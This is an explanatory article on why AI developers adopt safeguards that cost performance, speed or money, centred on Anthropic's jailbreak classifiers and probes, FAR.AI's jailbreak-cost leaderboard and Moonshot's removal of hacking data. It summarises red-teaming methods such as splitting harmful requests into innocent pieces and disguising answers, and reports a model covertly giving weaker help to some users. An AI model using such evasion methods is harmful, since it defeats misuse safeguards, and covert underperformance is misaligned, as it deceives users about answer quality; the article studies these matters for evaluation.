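# When firms adopt AI safeguards that cost performance, speed or money

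## What a safeguard costs and how adoption is observed

An AI safeguard is anything a developer or user adds to an AI system to stop it from doing harm or helping someone else do harm. Some safeguards change the model itself, as when a developer trains it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Others work outside the model. A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests or outputs and flags the dangerous ones, and a permission prompt requires a person to approve an AI agent's next action. Nearly all safeguards have drawbacks. The model may answer more slowly, need more computing power, do worse at some tasks or refuse harmless requests, and the developer may have to postpone a release.

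In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, the "alignment tax" or "safety tax" is whatever a developer or user gives up by using a safeguard. LessWrong's *Alignment tax*, an entry on a discussion forum popular in the field, describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and has no reason to leave it unaligned. With the maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. Real safeguards fall between these extremes, and firms have accepted or rejected a fair number of them. Eight cases from AI and two older ones from software security give some idea of what leads firms to adopt a safeguard despite its drawbacks.

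### The kinds of cost

Jan Leike, then head of alignment work at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post in circulation by January 2023. A performance tax is a drop in the model's performance on a task, compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, such as researchers' time and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a trained model aligned enough to release.

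Developers usually measure the performance tax as lost points on standard tests. Leike preferred to convert it into computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference (when answering requests) to recover its old score, the tax is T%. Generating two answers every time and keeping the better one doubles the compute, a 100% tax. Leike's post puts the tax at 40% for its other example, generating four answers on a tenth of tasks. By the post's own definition it should be 30%, since nine tenths of the tasks take one unit of compute each and the rest take four, for an average of 1.3. The conversion is useful because compute has a price. It fails when no amount of extra compute restores what the customer lost, as with a flat refusal.

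Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured a performance tax directly. They trained small language models from scratch and gave some of them about 1% extra text, all of it synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. On test scenarios with one good and one bad option, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. After further training, the treated models averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the untreated one across seven capability tests. That average hides a lot. In the version that got the extra text throughout, the score on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, and on everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%, while instruction-following did not move. A customer who needs the thing that got worse pays far more than 4 points. (The team could afford only one training run per version, so some of the gap may be chance.)

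The tax can also be negative. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human ratings to make them follow instructions, and Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. Firms don't need to be persuaded to adopt that kind of alignment, but the comparison left out content restrictions, which are the part customers complain about.

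Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and noted that most of the work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The relative cost is therefore lowest for firms that train the largest models. The alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 but later took about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Safeguards can still delay a release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of the company's head of safety systems.

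Leike's three categories omit or combine several costs that are important in practice. One is overhead, the extra compute, memory or time that a safeguard needs. A monitor that runs alongside a model doesn't change the model's test scores, but it uses compute on every request. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's expanded internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI built that system in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

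In the same system, a false positive (a harmless request or action that a safeguard wrongly flags) can stop a research run. A top-priority alert pages OpenAI's staff, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In a chatbot, a false positive more often means that a harmless question, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, goes unanswered.

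Safeguards can also add latency, the time a user waits for a response or an action. Requiring human approval adds the most. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that such approval is often impractical, because in a chat service with millions of users decisions come too fast for people to check them.

These drawbacks affect different people. The developer pays for development and overhead, at least until it raises prices. Delay reduces the developer's sales and leaves customers waiting. Latency and false positives affect users immediately, but affect the developer only when users leave, usually for a rival.

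### When a firm should be expected to adopt

A simple rule ties these costs to a decision. A firm adopts a safeguard when

losses avoided + revenue unlocked > running cost + demand lost.

"Losses avoided" means losses to the firm itself from lawsuits, clean-up and a damaged reputation. "Revenue unlocked" comes from customers who will buy only if the safeguard is in place. Running cost includes a year's share of the safeguard's development cost. This short form is enough to sort the cases, though economists have fuller versions, including models of how much suppliers invest in safety and the Gordon–Loeb model of security spending.

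A hypothetical firm spends $40 million a year on inference. Adding a classifier would raise that by 10%, or $4 million. Slower answers and wrongly blocked requests would drive away customers worth $3 million in profit. The classifier would also cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%. An incident would cost the firm $100 million, so this reduction is worth $2 million a year. A few banks will sign contracts worth $6 million in profit, but only if the firm runs the classifier. The benefits total $8 million and the costs $7 million, so the firm adopts the classifier.

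Now suppose that the incident would also cost people outside the firm $1 billion. This cost is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the firm causing it and its customers. Cutting the chance of the incident by two percentage points is worth $20 million a year to those people, but the firm leaves that benefit out of its calculation.

| Situation (invented figures, $ million a year) | Losses avoided | Revenue unlocked | Running cost | Demand lost | Net |
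|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks insist on the classifier | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| No bank asks for it | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | −5 |
| No bank asks, but every rival has one too | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| No bank asks, and the firm must cover 30% of outsiders' losses | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| No bank asks, and outsiders' losses count in full | 22 | 0 | 4 | 3 | +15 |

Without the banks, the firm refuses a safeguard whose total benefit to everyone would be three times its cost. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in AI as a market failure. Their example is a system that lets people make non-consensual intimate images, where the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to victims.

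The incident probability is the weak point of any such calculation, because for rare disasters it is close to a guess. If the invented firm believed that the classifier cut the risk from 9% to 1%, it would adopt the classifier even without the banks or a law. A bad incident can therefore change a firm's decision by changing what its managers believe, even if the safeguard and its price stay the same.

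### Four explanations for what firms do

Alignment researchers most often explain whether firms adopt a safeguard by how much performance, speed or money they would lose by using it. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to skip a safeguard, and gives limiting AI to its 2010 capabilities as an example that nobody would accept. Tice and colleagues likewise write that developers are more likely to implement safety techniques when the tax is low, and they include both lost capability and difficulty of implementation in the tax.

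All this is plausible, and at the extreme it must be true. For the moderate burdens that most real safeguards impose, it is closer to a working assumption than a finding. A percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing its base. OpenAI's 20% applies to the compute being monitored, which is only part of what the company spends. Leike pointed out that if the compute for automated alignment research came to 1% of a new system's development cost, a 1,000% tax on that research would raise it to 11%.

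Adoption may depend on whether customers notice the safeguard. Customers notice when a model refuses a request, but they never see the supplier's bill for monitoring. Leike's main market example fits this explanation at least as well as the one about size. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

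The third candidate is whether rivals bear the cost as well. Leike argued that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept significant taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. Bengio and colleagues agree that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing ground to less cautious competitors. OpenAI put this reasoning into its April 2025 safety framework, which provides, as Fortune (2025) reported, that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". But competition cannot be the only factor. As Leike noted, a monopolist would also rather sell a more capable model sooner, and in the table above the firm still refuses when every rival has the classifier (although it could then pass more of the cost on to its customers).

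Finally, adoption may depend on who bears the loss if the safeguard is missing. In the table's liability row, the classifier costs the same as before, but the firm changes its decision because it must now pay part of the loss. For AI, who bears the loss is mostly unsettled. Bengio and colleagues report that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

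These explanations overlap, so a single case will seldom separate them cleanly. For example, a law that requires a safeguard binds a firm's rivals and can also change who bears the losses. Which explanation is right affects how to deal with the tax. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has distinguished between making developers willing to accept the tax and reducing it. If the size of the tax almost entirely determines adoption, most of the effort should go into reducing it. Otherwise, a safeguard with a large tax might still spread under the right rules.

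Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from a group that works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argues that the cost-benefit picture fits a developer who shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a hurry, or one who will accept changes up to a fixed total cost and let the advocate choose them. It fits much less well when a developer is under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the developer is then trying to satisfy those groups. Adoption then depends heavily on whether outsiders can understand the measure and check that it is in place, and on who likes it. The invented firm's banks are a mild example, because they pay for a classifier they can point to, whether or not it was the best use of $4 million.

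### Grades of adoption

The claim that the industry has adopted a safeguard can mean at least four things. The safeguard may be published, so that a method or tool exists but nobody has to use it. It may be optional, so that it ships with a product but the customer has to switch it on. It may be the default, so that it is on unless the customer changes the setting. Or it may be mandatory, because the developer gives customers no way to turn it off or because a law or contract requires it. Customers decide for themselves whether an optional safeguard is worth the loss of performance, speed or money, but when it is the default, the developer makes that decision for everyone who never opens the settings.

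Promises are a poor guide to any of these grades. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. But they also cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The use of particular techniques is better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to resist, is almost universal among leading models, while tools that inspect a model's internal workings have seen little use in products.

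The cost of a safeguard also depends on how much of a firm's work it covers. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI could fairly have said that it had adopted monitoring, because it already monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but it did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. Since then it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a set level of capability.

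### Limits of the evidence

Most of the cost figures come from the companies that adopt the safeguards. OpenAI's 20% is its own current estimate, which it says varies substantially between workloads. A firm has reason to round such a figure up if it wants credit for its sacrifices, or down if it is selling the safeguard to customers. The benefits are also hard to check. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and then judge their own mitigations sufficient. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, and no standardised audits.

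Surveys are weaker evidence because a purchasing manager can tell an interviewer that safety comes first without giving anything up. Signed contracts, safeguard settings left on and customers who leave are better evidence, but vendors hold most of these data and seldom publish them.

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they watch each other closely. If three of them introduce similar classifiers within a few months, they may have decided independently, or two may have copied the first.

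The hardest bias to correct comes from the researchers, because those who expect firms to adopt only safeguards that sacrifice little performance, speed or money will mostly build that kind. The Redwood Research post describes its author's similar worry that taking the companies' point of view had led to too much thought about what someone with weak influence can achieve, and too little about how to bring about major changes. Firms can't be observed refusing a more demanding method that nobody developed, so the AI cases mostly involve safeguards that require little sacrifice. This is one reason to look at software makers as well, since they have had to decide about protections that visibly slowed their customers' machines.

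## Anthropic's classifiers against weapons and cyber misuse

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run classifiers against biological weapons since May 2025. In June 2026 it extended them to hacking and to most of biology and chemistry. The first version with a published overhead added almost a quarter to the computing power required, while its successor adds about 1%. By the time of the extension, the classifiers burdened customers more than Anthropic, because a weaker model could end up answering customers' harmless questions.

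### How the classifiers work

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some prompts and techniques, called jailbreaks, get the models to help anyway. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. It expects that someone trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use.

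Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence separate from the model. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules that allow some content (recipes for mustard) and forbid other content (recipes for mustard gas). With Claude's help, they turn the rules into a large set of invented requests and answers, translate these into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train two classifiers on the results, one to check the user's request and one to check the model's answer as it is generated and cut it off if necessary.

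Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much compute to be practical.

The company then built a lighter version of the classifiers and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. It cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

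A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test than the machine-written attacks. Of the 339 people who got the system to answer at least one of the eight questions, four got it to answer all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. The system had held for five days. Unlike a real attacker, participants had an automated grader to tell them when an answer was good enough. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

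Anthropic's account of the system's overhead and refusals has changed. In 2025 it wrote of "only minimal additional cost", and the research paper behind the system called it viable to deploy. The company then put a version into a commercial product. In Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that the same overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Both papers were written to recommend a new method, which may explain much of the difference.

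### The launch of Claude Opus 4

That product was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the public demonstration and had a lower target for false positives, and that they might be less robust as a result. They also had a narrower scope, covering only biological weapons at first, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company described their overhead as "moderate" but gave no number, so the 23.7% is at best a rough guide to the actual overhead.

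The smaller classifiers still did well against known attacks. In tests before the launch, Anthropic took 25 harmful biology questions, disguised them in 10,000 ways and blocked 99.7% of the attempts. It also replayed jailbreaks that had worked on an early version of the system. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the 3,000 hours of attacks. Such tests can't measure how well a system will block attacks nobody has thought of yet.

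In another of the report's tests, the team retrained a classifier on variations of reported jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The stricter classifier therefore blocks more legitimate questions from biology users, but a refusal rate averaged over all traffic doesn't show this because few customers ask such questions. Anthropic let some organisations apply for exemptions, after checking that they were legitimate and had basic security.

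Whether Anthropic had a choice about adopting the classifiers depends on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that require stronger protections for more capable models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy requires the stricter protections once a model can give significant help with weapons of mass destruction to people with a basic science background, and also when the company has not yet established that the model is sufficiently far below that threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections, but it called adopting them a precaution and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

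Anthropic's own rules therefore barred it from launching Opus 4 at that point with only its older protections. The rules required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but they did not specify how much to spend, and the company decided what that standard meant. In the safeguards report, it rejected any reading that would impose "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". No one outside the company could enforce the policy either. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same month, stresses that such plans are voluntary and that the US had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

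The classifiers also let Anthropic sell Opus 4 while it was still determining whether the model had crossed a threshold. The company wrote that this takes longer the closer a model comes to the threshold. Without the classifiers, it would have had to wait for the answer, and might then have needed them anyway. A moderate rise in compute was probably easier to accept than a delay to its best model.

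Anthropic adopted this safeguard about seven months before it tried the 1% version on customers' traffic, which is evidence against the view that firms adopt a safeguard only once its overhead is low. The size of the overhead mainly affected how large, strict and broad the first commercial version was.

### Cutting the overhead

Further testing exposed a weakness in the 2025 design. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Others got the model to disguise its answer so it looked harmless to anyone who had not read the question. The original classifiers read requests and answers separately and could miss the connection. These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a test of hard science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

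The team first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This raised the classifiers' compute use by half, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

Next the team put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the main one. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, but never refuses anything itself. A false alarm at this stage uses a little extra compute and customers don't notice it, so the team could make the first stage oversensitive. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The two stages together needed less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute, although much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient model in the second stage.

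The first stage now accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, because it still had to read everything. The team replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a long list of internal numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

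probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The guarded model has already done most of the computation by producing the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

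The probe was harder to train than to run. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to classify the exchange while the answer is still being generated. A dangerous exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. The team instead averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not set off an alarm, and weighted each position in the training text by the exponential of its score. With this weighting, harmless-looking stretches of a dangerous exchange have almost no effect on training, and confident false alarms in harmless exchanges have a large one.

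An earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, put the overhead of a separate classifier at about 25% and that of a probe near zero. The team's probes performed as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. They can also score an answer while the model is writing it, whereas a separate classifier always lags slightly behind. But nobody had yet attacked these probes directly, and the team warned that they might hold up worse than separate classifiers under such attacks.

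In the final system, the probe reads all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs. A "serious" jailbreak is one that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

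| Design | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Refusals per million requests | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 730 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 360 | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

If the 2025 design adds 23.7% to inference compute, 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which is consistent with the overhead of roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. However, the two published percentages have different bases. The 23.7% was for guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 1% is for Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 belongs to a more expensive class of model, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to its cost.

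The probe clearly reduced compute, but refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares 0.38% with 0.05%, or 3,800 refusals per million requests with 500. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, not the overall rate, and was estimated from a small sample. In the table, the older design refuses 730 requests per million, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses more requests than the cascade did.

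The jailbreak counts are small too. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could be partly luck. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. No one in the paid programme found one for the cascade either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

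Anthropic tested the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real requests without acting on the scores. The 500 per million are therefore requests it would have refused. Six months later, the same basic design was blocking real requests.

### Blocking biology to release sooner

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, because its safeguards were not yet strong enough for a general release. On 9 June the company launched a successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the same group with its cyber safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, went on sale to everyone.

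Anthropic's launch announcement lists classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers. When one of them flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. For most users, this fallback is much less annoying than a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that developers who connect to Fable through its API get a refusal by default and have to set up the fallback themselves. The card also confirms that the cyber safeguards use the cheap design, in which a probe screens all traffic and a classifier checks what the probe flags.

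Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and this had become a bigger drawback than the compute they used. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Requests get through only if they look clearly safe, so fewer dangerous ones slip past and a minor jailbreak reaches only the harmless edge of the blocked area. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to refine the classifier first, which would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

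Using a crude classifier let Anthropic start selling Fable at once, but it shifted most of the burden of Jan Leike's time-to-deployment tax to biologists, chemists and security researchers. In the adoption rule set out earlier, the revenue unlocked was the income from every other Fable customer during the weeks or months of delay it avoided, so the safeguard looks cheap to the firm even with a great many false positives. The safeguards still cost Anthropic something, because in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cyber safeguards.

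On average, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. (A session can contain many requests, so this isn't comparable with the 500 refusals per million requests above.) Most programmers would rarely have noticed, but the loss of capability could be drastic for a security researcher. In one test described in the system card, models try to turn known browser flaws into working exploits. The new model succeeded in 88.4% of trials without safeguards. Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable's cyber classifiers fire, succeeded in 8.8%.

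### Complaints, a reversal and a relaunch

Complaints began within hours. The trade site pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But much of the anger was about a restriction that affected far fewer people. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would, without telling the user, deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models.

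Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It worried that Fable might speed up other developers with weaker safeguards. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly published models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way, and the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else.

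A day after the launch, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Its revised system card, dated 11 June, describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. The restriction stayed, and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

A probe that adds 1% to the supplier's compute is easy to adopt because customers don't see it and so don't complain. Anthropic's hidden limit failed because it gave paying customers worse answers, and they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the model's best. Anthropic's disclosure set off the complaints, so a less open company might have kept such a limit for longer.

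On 12 June the United States applied export controls to both models, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

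By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier added little security despite its extra false positives. The company tested several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and two from other developers, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the bypass, but if it is right, the classifier did more to get the product back on sale than to stop attackers. That fits Redwood Research's account of developers under pressure from regulators.

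Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in only a few hours that got past the classifiers on single questions about offensive hacking. According to its statement in the system card, after about two more days of work the testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one.

### Narrower blocks and verified access

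On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a more precise one. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, these changes cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected them to help most with clinical work and with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. The new version arrived 59 days after the launch, so "weeks or months" was a fair estimate of how long the launch would have been delayed without the broad classifier.

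The improvement helped professional biologists much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Meanwhile, its own staff were using Mythos models for such work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, and notes that life science research tasks "are currently blocked in our most capable model".

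A classifier that fires less often may also miss more dangerous requests. Anthropic wrote that it had verified the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give the rate of missed dangerous requests before or after the change. Fallbacks fell by 85%, but outsiders can't tell how much of that drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold.

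The company had published more about earlier systems. The 2025 classifiers missed 4.4% of machine-written jailbreaks, and the version tested for Opus 4 missed 0.3% of the disguised biology questions. On a benchmark of exploit writing, Fable 5's cyber safeguards missed 3 of 410 runs and flagged the rest after an average of 27 turns. These figures all come from tests. Misses in real traffic are harder to measure, because someone first has to find the dangerous requests that got through. Anthropic's 2025 account of its protections describes slower, more powerful monitors that check conversations afterwards and can estimate the miss rate, but it doesn't report an estimate.

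Outsiders also had little information. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about the next model's chemical and biological risks, points out that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of those risks, although it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine other dangers.

That next model arrived in September 2026, again in Fable and Mythos versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool will see the cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them. Anthropic's system card for the new model says that its cyber classifiers fire less often than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5, a less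 capable model.

The September release also shows directly how much the safeguards reduce performance, since its two forms differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic notes that weaker models completed most of the tasks on which the safeguards intervened, which probably lowered Fable's scores. The gap of about five points is larger than the average loss that Tice and colleagues found for their alignment training. Anthropic still sold Fable 5.1, which beat OpenAI's competing model by 18 points in Anthropic's comparison.

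Anthropic offers verification to people whose work the classifiers block. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards and leaves the other safeguards in place. Its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security teams, at first only with Opus and Sonnet models. By September the biology programme had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, but it had yet to open to scientists generally, and only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the model's successor, which is available to vetted organisations, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Verification lets Anthropic keep a broad classifier for the public without losing every professional customer, but legitimate researchers have to apply, pass the checks and wait.

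## What other AI developers did about the same dangers

Anthropic's competitors faced similar decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In July 2026, safeguards still varied widely in strength. An attacker could find a reliable jailbreak for one leading model for an estimated $58, but would have needed more than $14,000 for two others. That autumn, two developers went beyond classifiers and refusals. The Chinese company Moonshot deliberately made a model worse at hacking before publishing it, and OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned release because it had done badly in alignment tests.

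### Comparing the safeguards

Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a new model with their own previous one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four companies' models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software that recombines the components into new attacks, and then ran several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For each model, the team estimated how much an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

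Finding an attack that worked in every field cost FAR.AI $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack on Grok 4.5 for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successful attacks used material that anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence that some other developer already uses.

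The dollar figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The figures also measure only resistance to attack, so a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score in biology. Fable 5 was still refusing nearly every biology question when FAR.AI published its results on 29 July.

A fairer comparison would also count the harmless requests that each model refuses. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for national security and public safety, measures whether safeguards prevent harmful answers and whether they still allow helpful ones. In its original results, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score of the models tested.

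Even a well-protected model may have strong safeguards only in the areas its developer has worked on. Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes models that take a long time to jailbreak for certain misuse requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also found large differences between companies. Some of the latest models took about half an hour to jailbreak, and others took about five hours.

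### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot publishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This rules out most of the safeguards that Anthropic uses. A downloader can leave out a classifier, and people can retrain a published model to stop refusing requests. The developer also cannot recall the model or fix its safeguards later, but can try to avoid teaching it dangerous skills during training.

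It did not do this effectively with Kimi K3, released in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. K3 was still well behind the best American models, which the testers ran with their safeguards switched off. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models managed it on about 20. But in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. (The network had no active defenders.)

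For the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning. It kept the training in general coding. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
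|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model kept about five sixths of its improvement over K3, so the released version is still a far better hacking tool than K3, which had worried the government testers.

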